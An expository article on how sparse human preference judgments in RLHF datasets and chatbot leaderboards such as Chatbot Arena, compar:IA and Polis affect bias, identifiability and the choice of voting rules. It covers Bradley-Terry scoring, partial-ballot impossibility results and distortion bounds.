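# Incomplete Rater Coverage in Human Preference Data: Bias, Instability and How Much Coverage Is Enough

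## What it means for raters to see only some of the outputs

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, ask people, called raters, which of several answers they prefer. The companies use these preferences to train new models, and public websites use similar preferences to rank finished ones. The outputs that raters judge are usually single responses to a prompt, but on the ranking sites the outputs are whole models, each represented by whatever responses it happened to give. Each rater typically compares only a handful of outputs out of thousands, and the organisers combine these partial judgments into one set of scores.

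Coverage means which outputs each rater judged, and which pairs of outputs they compared, out of all the possible judgments. A table can show this with a row for each rater and a column for each output. In the invented example below, six raters each compared one pair out of five outputs.

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher) | won | lost | | | |
| 2 (teacher) | lost | won | | | |
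| 3 (teacher) | won | | lost | | |
| 4 (programmer) | | won | lost | | |
| 5 (programmer) | | | won | lost | |
| 6 (programmer) | | | | lost | won |

Eighteen of the table's thirty cells are empty, and real data typically has a much larger share of empty cells. Each row is a partial ballot, meaning a rater's judgments on only some of the outputs. Ranking A to E requires assumptions about the blanks, and different assumptions can produce different rankings from the same judgments.

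### From judgments to reward models and rankings

Developers use such judgments in training mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank outputs on some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to train a separate reward model, which can score any response, including those no rater has seen. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they start from the same incomplete table of judgments.

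The reward model fills the empty cells, and its mistakes can grow in the last step, when a developer trains the language model toward high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the developer pushes hard, a small gap between the scores of two responses can shift a large amount of probability from one to the other.

An arena is a public site that ranks AI models from visitors' votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor writes a prompt and the site picks two anonymous models to answer it. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. The site, now called Arena, had gathered more than 82 million votes by June 2026, according to Arena (2026).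 The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA. On both sites, a statistical model turns the votes into one score per AI model.

### Four kinds of gap

Some pairs of outputs are never compared directly. No rater in the table compared A with E, so any conclusion about that pair depends on a chain of other comparisons (A with C, C with D, D with E) and on an assumption about how their results combine. Without rater 5, no comparison would connect A, B and C to D and E. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, identifies a connected network of matchups as one of the assumptions behind the site's scores.

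Other outputs have been compared, but by too few people. E has a 100% win rate because one programmer preferred it to D in its only comparison. A different programmer on a different day might have preferred D, which would have given E a win rate of 0%.

A less obvious gap opens when each rater judges too few outputs to link their opinions across them. If no rater who compared A with B also compared C with D, the data cannot show whether the people who like A also like C. This hardly matters for an average score, but it matters a great deal for finding out whether raters fall into camps, or whether some small set of outputs would give every person at least one they like. Anonymous sites tend to create this gap by design. Compar:IA asks for no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026), so an analyst cannot connect a visitor's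 votes over time.

Finally, an output may reach mainly one kind of rater. Only teachers saw A, and only programmers saw D and E. If the two professions have different tastes, A's score reflects teachers' tastes as well as A's quality. Compar:IA has been widely used in schools and universities, so its voters probably differ from French chatbot users at large. Visitors also influence which models they judge. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) finds that 19% of the site's decisive French-language votes came from a mode in which users pick the two models themselves.

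How much an unrepresentative pool of raters matters depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes raters who only extend the designers' judgments to new cases, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have some authority as representatives of the public. A pool made up only of teachers is enough for the first role, provided they answer as the designers would, but it undermines any claim that the raters represent the public.

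More data of the same kind will not necessarily close all of these gaps. A thousand new raters who each compared one random pair would show whether raters prefer A or E, and would give E enough comparisons overall. But because each rater would judge only one pair, the data still would not show how a rater's opinion on one pair relates to their opinion on another.

### Turning comparisons into scores and winners

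The standard tool for getting from scattered comparisons to a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output one score and makes the log-odds that one output beats another (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal to the difference of their scores. Writing s(A) for the score of A, this means

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Suppose A has a score of 1.5, B of 0.4 and C of 0. The gap of 1.1 between A and B gives A a 75% chance of winning, and the gap of 0.4 between B and C gives B about 60%. The gap of 1.5 between A and C means A should beat C about 82% of the time, even if no one has compared them. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that only the differences between scores have a meaning. Analysts therefore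 fix the scale by convention, for example by making the scores average zero.

An analyst finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Reward models usually learn the same way, except that a neural network computes the score r from the prompt and the response. Training minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))) over all comparisons. Each term is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one.

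The prediction for an unseen pair is only as good as the assumption that one score per output is enough. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) allows a check of this assumption, using votes between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on Chatbot Arena. The two models' results against the same other models implied that the larger would win 60.3% of decisive votes between them, and it won 64.7% of 7,797. The prediction favored the right model and its error was modest, but that error can't be measured for pairs that raters never compared directly and that are linked only through other outputs.

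Three other concepts come from voting theory. The plurality winner is the output that the largest number of raters put first. The Condorcet winner is the output that beats every other output in a head-to-head majority vote; sometimes no such output exists. The Borda score of an output is the share of comparisons it wins against opponents drawn from a stated distribution. In symbols, Borda(A) is the average of P(A beats X) over opponents X drawn from that distribution, where P is now the share of raters who prefer A to X.

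These can disagree even when every rater has ranked everything. Imagine 100 raters and three outputs. Forty raters rank them A, B, C; thirty-five rank them C, B, A; and twenty-five rank them B, C, A. With each opponent equally likely, the results are:

| Output | First choices | Head-to-head results | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | loses to B 40–60, loses to C 40–60 | 0.40 |
| B | 25 | beats A 60–40, beats C 65–35 | 0.625 |
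| C | 35 | beats A 60–40, loses to B 35–65 | 0.475 |

A wins on plurality but has the lowest Borda score, while B is the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices. The Borda and Condorcet winners can also differ. If 51 raters instead rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A, then A beats both rivals by 51 to 49, but B has the higher Borda score (0.745 against 0.51) because everyone prefers it to C. This matters in practice because Bradley-Terry training, under ideal conditions, ranks outputs by Borda score, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

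Condorcet winners occur in real data. In early Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 beat every other model that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) selected for comparison, although the win rates among those models did not fit a consistent ordering.

### Which errors more data will cure

Missing judgments cause three kinds of problems, which have different remedies. The mildest is sampling error, which arises from chance in which raters answered. If 55% of all possible raters prefer A to B, a random sample of 100 will typically miss that figure by about 5 points, and nearly one sample in five will show B tied or ahead. With 10,000 raters, the typical miss falls to half a point. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so anyone with the budget to collect more votes can make it as small as they like.

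Collecting more votes from the same mix of raters does not reduce bias. Suppose teachers and programmers each make up half of the users, and 70% of teachers but only 40% of programmers prefer A to B. The true overall figure is 55%. If teachers cast 90% of the votes on this pair, the result will settle at 67%, and a million more votes from the same mix will only make the wrong number look more certain. An analyst who knows each voter's profession can correct the bias by reweighting the votes. An analyst without that information would see no sign of the bias in the votes.

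Time can bias a result in the same way. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters gave this verdict more often over time, and voters who joined later gave it more often than those who joined earlier. A model that collected its votes in 2023 was therefore judged less harshly than one released a year later, and collecting more votes on the newer model would not make their rejection rates comparable. However, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend during 2024. This is somewhat reassuring for arena rankings, which depend mostly on which model wins each comparison.

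The last sort of problem is worse than bias because the quantity of interest is non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind being collected would not determine it. Suppose half of raters prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and each rater answers only one of the two questions. The people who prefer A might be the same people who prefer C, in which case a developer who ships A and C would give half of the public both of their favourites and the other half neither. Or they might be the people who prefer D, in which case everyone would get exactly one favourite. The votes would split 50–50 on both questions either way, so a million more raters who each answered one question could not distinguish these cases, but a few hundred who answered both could.

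An assumption can produce a number for a non-identifiable quantity without adding any evidence. The Bradley-Terry score gap between A and E in the first table is such a number. Two people actually compared A and B, but readers can't see this difference between the two gaps in a published list of scores.

### How reward modeling differs from an election

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how reward modeling differs from the elections that voting theorists have mostly studied. An election has a fixed list of candidates, theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them, and the usual purpose is to pick a winner. In reward modeling, the outputs are effectively unlimited because a language model can always write another response. Each rater sees few outputs, each output reaches few raters, and there is no guarantee about which raters judge which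 outputs. The developer also wants a function that can score responses nobody has written yet, rather than a single winner.

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways a reward model has to generalize: from the responses that raters judged to new responses, from the prompts in the dataset to the prompts that users will write, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. Having every rater judge every output would therefore still not be enough, because it would establish only what these raters think of these outputs.

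Arenas are somewhere in between. They rank a definite list of models, much like candidates in an election, but the prompts and voters are whichever happen to arrive. A model's score is a forecast of how it will do on prompts that nobody has typed yet.

### How empty real tables are

Community Alignment, a preference dataset with raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, has relatively high rater coverage. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built it partly to have several raters judge the same prompts, and 2,582 of its prompts have at least ten raters. HH and PRISM, two earlier datasets they use for comparison, have one rater per prompt. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, with a median of 67 comparisons per rater.

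Even so, the table is almost empty. The dataset's codebook lists 90,256 conversations and 25,959 distinct sets of opening responses. Multiplying raters by sets gives about 93.5 million cells, and each conversation fills at most one, so roughly one cell in a thousand contains a judgment. Some cells are unavoidably empty because raters worked in five languages. Coverage is even thinner after the opening turn because raters wrote their own follow-up prompts. The second turn has 68,596 distinct sets of responses for about 84,000 conversations, or 1.2 raters per set. Denser coverage is possible on a smaller scale, as in one of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which has three to five raters on every pair of responses.

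For arenas, the best evidence is the August 2024 Chatbot Arena log, because it includes an identifier for each voter. The identifier comes from a network address, so it may represent a household or an office. Chen and colleagues count 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 identifiers, about 3.7 votes each, on 129 models. Those models form 8,256 possible pairs, so the average voter judged at most four of them. Participation is also uneven. On pairs of fixed-version models, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes.

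Many pairs of models have no votes. In the Arena data that Ameli and colleagues analysed, voters had made almost 1.4 million comparisons by September 2024 but had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 pairs, or 42%. In the August log, Bakshi and colleagues found that 2,650 pairs, under a third, had at least 50 decisive votes.

A later release from the site, then called LMArena, contains about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 (LMArena, 2025). It labels sessions but not voters. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, so there are about 1.4 votes per session. *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the same data, adds that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. Nearly every comparison between individual responses therefore has only one judge.

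HUMAINE, another public leaderboard, does record who its raters are. It has 174,000 votes on 33 models, but some groups of raters cast few of them. In the data that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used, one ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and another cast 1,392. When the votes were split by kind of rater, the analysis had to drop 18 of the 33 models to keep the comparisons within each group connected.

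## Which collective decisions partial ballots can reveal

Whether an almost empty table of ratings is a problem depends on what the organiser wants to learn from it. Some collective results depend only on how outputs compare in pairs, so raters who each see two outputs can supply all the data needed. Other results depend on a fact about each rater's whole ranking, such as their favourite output, which they can't report after seeing only part of the list. The organiser therefore has to decide what the combined result should mean before deciding how many outputs to show each rater.

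### Why pairs do not reveal a favourite

*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) examines which voting rules can be computed from partial ballots. It assumes a population of raters who each have a ranking of all m outputs. The organiser names any set of up to t outputs and learns exactly what share of the population would put that set in each possible order. For a pair, this is one number, such as 60% preferring A to B, and for three outputs it is the shares of six possible orders. The organiser can ask about as many sets as they like and use earlier answers to choose the next set. Real organisers get only a sample of individual answers, so a rule that can't be computed in this setting also can't be computed with any number of real raters.

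Three outputs are enough to show the difficulty. The second population below is the first one with A and B swapped.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters rank | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| The other half rank | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against C | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| B against C | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| First places | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | A 0%, B 50%, C 50% |

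An organiser who asks raters only to compare pairs gets three even splits from either population, yet A is the favourite of half the raters in one and of nobody in the other. If the outputs are answers to a medical question, raters in the first population either love or hate A and find B tolerable, while in the second the reverse is true. A developer choosing a chatbot's default answer would probably want to know which population they have, but they can't find out from pairwise comparisons alone.

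This example does not fully prove the point, because C shares first place in both populations and an organiser who always named C would always be right. A slightly richer example rules out that strategy. Half of the raters put A first and the other half put it last, and each half splits evenly over the order of B and C. Every pair again splits 50–50, but A now has 50% of first places and the other two have 25% each. Populations built the same way around B and around C give identical pair results but different plurality winners, so the organiser can only guess and will be right one time in three.

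The same thing happens with longer lists, even when each ballot leaves out just one output. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz construct a population in which every ranking puts A and B next to each other, and a coin toss places each other output above or below the pair. A comes just ahead of B if the number of outputs above them is even, and just behind B if it is odd. Swapping A and B in every ranking gives a second population. A ballot that omits A or B doesn't show their order, and a ballot that omits any other output doesn't show whether the number above the pair was even or odd, so the two populations look identical. But when no outputs are above the pair, the number is zero, which is even, so some raters in the original population rank A first and none rank B first. From this the paper proves that, unless ballots cover all m outputs, no method can guarantee better than a 1 in m chance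 of naming the plurality winner.

With ten outputs and ballots of nine, the hidden difference in this construction is small, because only one rater in 256 ranks A first. Ballots of two can hide a much larger difference. If every rater in the three-output example also ranks seven further outputs below A, B and C, the two populations still give the same pair results, but A has half of the first places in one population and none in the other.

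Partial ballots can also fail to reveal the winner under single transferable vote, which repeatedly removes the output with the fewest first places and passes its votes to each rater's next choice. The proof arranges the outputs in a circle and makes almost all raters who favour one output rank the next output in the circle last. When an output drops out, the next one therefore gains almost no votes from it and drops out too. A small group of raters determines which output drops out first, and therefore which one wins, but the possible rankings of this group look the same on every partial ballot.

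These results concern how many outputs a rater sees, not how many they rank. Plurality needs only each rater's favourite, so a rater who reads all fifty answers and names one gives the organiser enough information. A ranking of forty-nine answers is not enough if the rater never saw the fiftieth, because it might have been their favourite.

### Rules that small ballots can support

Plurality is a positional scoring rule, meaning that each place in a rater's ranking earns a fixed number of points. With four outputs, plurality gives 1, 0, 0 and 0 points for first to fourth place, and the Borda rule gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. Ballots of two are enough for Borda because an output's points from one rater equal the number of outputs that the rater places below it. Its total across raters is therefore the sum of its pairwise results, which can be calculated without knowing who gave which answer or how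 anyone ranked the other outputs.

Larger ballots can reveal the results of more voting rules, though perhaps not the ones an organiser expects. Suppose raters see three of the four outputs and name the best. A rater's overall favourite appears in three of the four possible triples and wins them all. Their second choice wins only the triple that leaves out the favourite. Counting wins therefore gives the four places scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, which is closer to plurality than Borda is but still different. The difference from plurality remains large on longer lists. If raters name the best of eight outputs drawn at random from fifty, their second favourite of the fifty will win 86% as often as their favourite. Such a count therefore does not measure the share of people who like each output best.

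The general formula counts sets in the same way. Take an output that a rater ranks in place j out of m. The number of t-output ballots on which it would come k-th is

C(j − 1, k − 1) × C(m − j, t − k),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The ballot must include k − 1 of the j − 1 outputs the rater likes better and t − k of the m − j they like less. Each value of k from 1 to t gives one scoring rule, and an organiser can also compute any weighted sum of these. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, had already shown that random ballots of size t can estimate every rule in this family. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz add that no other scoring rule is possible. For t = 2 the family contains only Borda, its reverse and the trivial rule that scores everything equally.

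Average utility is how much raters value an output on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that pairwise data cannot reveal the ranking of outputs by average utility without information about who the raters are.

### How many sets the organiser must ask about

Even when ballots of a given size can reveal the winner in principle, doing so may require many different ballots. Suppose every pair of outputs splits 50–50 except that A beats B by 51 to 49. A then has the highest Borda score, but only a ballot containing both A and B can reveal this. An organiser who wants to be certain of the Borda winner must therefore be ready to cover all of the roughly m²/2 pairs among m outputs. For a rule that needs triples, the decisive difference can lie in any of about m³/6 triples. In general, the number of ballots needed grows as m to the power of the smallest ballot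 size that suffices for the rule. Larger ballots reduce the number by a constant factor (a ballot of four contains six pairs) but do not change the exponent.

A Condorcet winner is much cheaper to find, because the organiser can stop caring about an output once it loses. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz describe a method that Ariel Procaccia published in 2008. The organiser runs a knockout tournament, in which any Condorcet winner must survive, and then compares the survivor with every output it has not yet met. If it loses or ties any of these comparisons, no Condorcet winner exists. For the 129 models in the 2024 Chatbot Arena data, the requirements are:

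| Result wanted | Smallest ballot | Different sets to ask about, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, if there is one | 2 models | 249, if each answer guides the next question |
| Borda winner | 2 models | 8,256 |
| Most wins in groups of three | 3 models | 349,504 |
| Plurality or single transferable vote winner | 129 models | 1 |

These are counts of sets rather than raters, and each set needs enough raters to estimate its result.

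Knowing the results for only some of the pairs gives a weak guarantee of identifying the Borda winner. With three outputs, an analyst who knows one pair's exact result can guarantee at most a one-in-three chance of naming the winner, and knowing two pairs raises this to one in two. According to a bound in the same paper, an analyst who knew the exact results for the 42% of pairs that Arena voters had compared could guarantee at most about a 43% chance. But the bound comes from a population in which every pair the analyst asks about is tied, and real models are rarely so evenly matched.

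The practical way to choose a plurality winner is to shorten the list until people can judge all of it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which AI and human experts produce a set of collective statements, and every participant then rates each statement on a five-point scale and ranks the whole set. The final vote has no missing judgments, but it cannot restore whatever the earlier steps discarded. In the earlier example with 100 raters, A won on plurality, but if a shortlist had left out C, all of C's supporters would have moved to B and B would have won.

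### Choosing a set that represents everyone

Sometimes the organiser wants several outputs instead of one winner, chosen so that people with different views each find something they agree with. This problem arises on a large scale in Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation. Participants (the raters) submit short comments (the outputs) and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's comments. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studies 119 Polis conversations and notes that Anthropic has also used the platform, working with about a thousand US adults to draft a foundational document for language models.

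Choosing the most popular comments can shut out a very large minority. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, the top of the list will come entirely from the first set. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, instead aim for a standard called justified representation. If there are n raters and the organiser chooses k comments, then in any group of at least n/k raters who all approve some comment in common, at least one member must approve a chosen comment. With k = 5, the rule applies to any fifth of the raters who share an approved comment, so the 49% cannot go entirely unrepresented. The standard is undemanding because one such member is enough for the whole group. An extended version requires that any group of at least ℓ × n/k raters who all approve the same ℓ comments include someone who approves at least ℓ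 of the chosen comments.

Votes on Polis are sparse. A Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing gathered 197 comments, and participants voted on an average of 10.57 of them, about 5%. Such low coverage is common where new comments keep arriving. In the open-ended conversations that Gelauff examined, the median participant voted on 15% of the comments available to them, compared with 93% in conversations where few new comments got through.

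Approval rates for single comments cannot show whether a set of comments represents the raters, because that depends on how the groups of supporters overlap. Suppose half of the raters approve only comment 1, the other half approve both 2 and 3, and the organiser will choose two comments. All three have 50% approval, but if the organiser leaves out comment 1, half of the raters will approve neither of the chosen comments. Only ballots that cover at least two of the three comments can reveal that 2 and 3 share their supporters and that 1 has different ones.

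### Fixed and adaptive question plans

If these three comments are among hundreds that nobody likes, a fixed plan, which chooses all the questions before voting starts, has to cover a good share of all pairs to be likely to include two of the three together. The number of questions therefore grows as m². An adaptive plan can first ask about every comment, find the three with 50% approval, and then ask the same raters about all three.

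In more elaborate examples, even larger ballots can't tell the comments apart. In one example with seven comments, a third of raters approve each comment and a ninth approve both comments in each pair. Only ballots that cover at least three comments can distinguish them, so a fixed plan needs on the order of m³ questions. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues used a computer search to find an example with 73 comments that ballots covering any ten can't distinguish, which raises the requirement to the order of m¹¹.

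They conclude that fixed plans are impractical, but the m¹¹ bound concerns very large chosen sets. For a set of 72 comments, the bound still allows a smaller fixed plan to succeed up to about 72 times in 73. By the paper's formula, the set must contain some 3,700 comments before the bound forces the chance of success below one half. The m² and m³ results are more relevant to a consultation that will report five or ten comments, and they already require many raters. If each rater voted on ten random comments out of 197, at least 43,000 raters would be needed to get 100 votes on every pair, and over a million to get 100 votes on every triple.

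The adaptive algorithm avoids this by always asking about other comments alongside the current selection. It scores a set of comments by averaging the raters' contributions. A rater contributes 1 for the first comment in the set they approve, a further 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The simplest version, which assumes exact answers, works as follows.

1. Start with any k comments as the current set.
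2. Show raters ballots of t comments, each made up of the whole current set and t − k others, until every other comment has appeared.
3. Use the answers to find the comment that would raise the score most if it joined the set. If it would raise the score by less than 1/k, stop.
4. Otherwise, add that comment, drop the one whose removal costs least, and return to step 2.

The stopping rule ensures representation. If n/k raters approved the same comment but nothing in the set, adding that comment would give each of them their first approved comment and raise the score by at least 1/k. So when no comment would raise the score that much, no such group exists. The process must also end, because each swap raises the score by at least 1/k² and the score cannot exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

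The number of questions grows as m × k² × log k, so for a given k it is proportional to the number of comments. Choosing five of 197 comments with ballots of 20 takes at most 742 questions if groups as small as 20% of raters must be protected, and at most 106 if the organiser protects only groups of 40% or more.

Each of those questions, however, assumes an exact answer from the whole population. With one rater per ballot, the algorithm has to repeat each question until the estimates are accurate enough, and the number of raters proven to be sufficient grows as m × k⁶ × log k × log m. For selecting five of 197 comments with 95% certainty, the formula gives more than four billion raters. Protecting only the larger groups reduces this to about 13 million. No real consultation could recruit enough raters to rely on this guarantee, although these figures are upper limits and the algorithm may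 well succeed with far fewer.

### Tests on Polis and Reddit votes

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues therefore also tested a version that wastes fewer votes. It reuses old votes after the set changes, shows promising comments more often, and makes a swap as soon as the evidence favours one. Its proven worst-case guarantee is slightly weaker.

The main test used 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 raters and 31 to 1,719 comments. Each simulated rater voted on 20 comments, and the algorithm chose sets of five, seven or ten. The researchers removed comments that more than 60% of participants approved, because they would have made representation trivial. They then checked whether any further comment would raise the set's score by more than 1/k. The economical version passed this check in 83% of runs. In the other runs, it came close enough to protect any group a third larger than the standard requires.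 The basic version often failed with so few raters. Choosing the most approved comments failed in 38% of cases, even when every vote was available. A set can fail the check and still meet the standard, because the check is stricter.

A second test combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, with 608 raters and 2,135 comments. About a quarter of raters approved at most one of the ten most approved comments, while about 60% approved seven or more. With complete information, the adaptive method cut the share of raters who approved at most one selected comment to under 10%. The version that uses fewer votes achieved a similar spread of approvals, although each rater voted on less than 1% of the comments.

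These results are encouraging, but they have a serious limitation because most of the votes were missing from the original data and had to be predicted. The researchers filled them in with matrix factorization, which assumes that people's opinions follow a few shared patterns. The algorithm did not use this technique, but it was tested on raters whose opinions the technique had partly generated. Real participants may be less regular, so a live trial would be more convincing.

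### When opinions have structure

The impossibility results all rely on populations constructed so that partial ballots miss something, and they can fail once we know a little about real opinions. Suppose the outputs differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. Then pairwise comparisons are enough to find the plurality winner. For any two answers next to each other in length, the share of raters who prefer the longer one equals the share whose favourite is at least that long. The differences between successive shares give the proportion of raters who rank each answer first.

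In the three-output example, if B is the answer of medium length, the even split between A and B means that half of the raters like A best. The even split between B and C means that the other half like C best, so nobody likes B best, as in the first population. If A is in the middle, the same reasoning gives the second population. The pair results don't show which output is in the middle, but an organiser might learn that from the outputs themselves or from a few hundred full rankings. If the organiser guesses the order wrong, the calculation will give the wrong favourites, and the organiser can't detect the mistake from these pair results. Without an assumption of this kind, an analyst can at most list which outputs could still win, given the missing judgments.

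Simulations suggest that Borda is much easier to approximate from partial ballots in practice than in the worst case. Bentert and Skowron generated populations ranking 50 outputs, some with opinions arranged along a line, some divided into three camps and some with no pattern. When each rater compared one random pair, a few hundred raters were usually enough to pick an output whose true Borda score was close to the best. Almost any choice does well on this test when the outputs are nearly tied, but a near-best output is often what an organiser needs.

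Rules based on head-to-head majorities needed more data. Bentert and Skowron also tested a rule that picks the output whose worst head-to-head result is best, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. Finding that output took about a thousand raters ranking eight outputs each. Fifty outputs make 1,225 pairs, so a thousand raters who judge one pair each supply less than one vote per pair on average, while a thousand who rank eight outputs each supply about 23.

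### When early raters steer later ones

Adaptive plans save votes by letting earlier answers decide what later raters see, which gives early raters extra influence. Polis, for example, gives each comment a priority that sets its relative chance of appearing next. Gelauff reconstructs the formula from the source code. Priority rises with the share of voters who agree and falls with the share who pass. Other things being equal, a comment whose first five viewers all pass has 1/1,296 the priority of one whose first five viewers all agree, so few later participants may ever see it. After ten votes, a comment that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with. New comments get a bonus, but it fades within a couple of dozen votes.

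The economical algorithm of Halpern, Kehne and colleagues gives unlucky comments a better chance. It judges each comment by the largest benefit that is plausible given the votes so far, so a comment with few votes still looks worth showing. But its guarantee assumes that every rater is a random draw from the population. In the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, 26% of the responses came in the first 24 hours, and people who respond within a day of an announcement may well differ from those who come later. An organised group could also arrive early on purpose. Too few participants may remain to vote on comments submitted late, so Halpern, Kehne and colleagues suggest a submission deadline.

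A fixed random plan avoids these weaknesses because no rater affects what another sees. An organiser can keep some of that protection by letting the adaptive method fill only part of each ballot and drawing the rest at random. This leaves fewer votes for the adaptive method to assign, but every comment keeps receiving votes that earlier raters could not influence. Comparing the two parts would also show whether early votes had skewed the algorithm's selections.

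## How many judgments to take from each rater

An organiser who can afford 10,000 comparisons can ask 10,000 people for one each, or 1,000 people for ten each. The first plan reaches more people, so it usually gives a better estimate of average opinion. The second shows how one person's opinions relate to each other, which the first can't do at any sample size. Many datasets can't show this either, even when raters answer dozens of questions, because organisers typically don't keep the identifiers that would connect a rater's answers, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*.

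### What single comparisons hide

A vote records which output a rater preferred, but not how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much harm this can do. They represent how much each rater values each output as a utility between 0 and 1. They assume that each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which an output's score is β times its utility to that rater. The temperature β sets how reliably raters choose the output they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost never choose the output they value less.

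The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the method selects. A distortion of 2 means that for some population the method gets only half of the utility it could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater gives one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

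which is about half of β once β is large. Collecting more raters doesn't help, because the bound already assumes an unlimited number of them.

| β | How often a rater picks an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 |

The proof uses a minority with a strong preference and a majority with a weak one. Suppose β is 5. A fifth of raters value output A at 1 and every other output at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other output at 0.1. When A is compared with any other output, almost everyone in the first group votes for A, and so do about 38% of the second group, because their preference against A is weak. Together these votes give A almost exactly 50%. The other outputs also tie with one another, since each rater values them all equally. An organiser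 with a hundred outputs can therefore only guess which one is A, even though A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08.

The votes don't show this difference because the choice curve is S-shaped. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves a vote only about four times as far from 50% (49 percentage points against 12). The majority is four times as large, so the two groups' votes roughly cancel out. If the curve were a straight line, a preference ten times as strong would move the vote ten times as far, and counting votes would find the output with the highest average utility.

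Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the limit still holds when the organiser uses earlier answers to choose each new pair. Gölz and colleagues prove that a better way of combining the votes, Nash learning from human feedback, has distortion that exactly matches this limit. It trains a language model toward a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. Standard reward modeling does worse. Even when the developer can move the language model as far as they like, the distortion is at least about β, and the best proven upper bound grows with β². The distortion can be unbounded if the outputs in a pair are drawn in a correlated way.

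These are worst cases, and they depend heavily on β. If raters choose as noisily as in the first row of the table, the unavoidable loss is small. The bound is most worrying when people choose reliably but care to very different degrees, for instance when the choice of response affects safety for a few users but only style for the rest.

### Why extra comparisons may go to waste

Asking each rater more questions does not solve this problem for standard reward modeling or Nash learning. The proof for single comparisons no longer works when each rater makes several, but Gölz and colleagues extend the same bound to any number of comparisons per rater. Their extension covers any method that selects a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1 in m, where m is the number of outputs. A Condorcet loser is an output that loses a head-to-head majority vote against every other output. Both standard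 reward modeling and Nash learning meet this condition.

If the passionate group in the example shrinks from 20% to 19% of raters, A loses to every rival by about 49.5 to 50.5. Its average utility is still more than twice that of any rival, but a method that respects majorities must avoid A, however many questions each rater answers. An organiser therefore has to decide whether a strong minority preference should ever outweigh a weak majority one. If it shouldn't, the result isn't a defect that more data per rater should fix.

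An organiser who wants to weigh intensity needs a method that uses the links between each rater's answers. Suppose each rater in the original example compares A with two different rivals, choosing independently each time given their own utilities. About 62% of raters will give the same verdict on A both times, compared with 50% for any other output, and this difference identifies A as the output that divides people.

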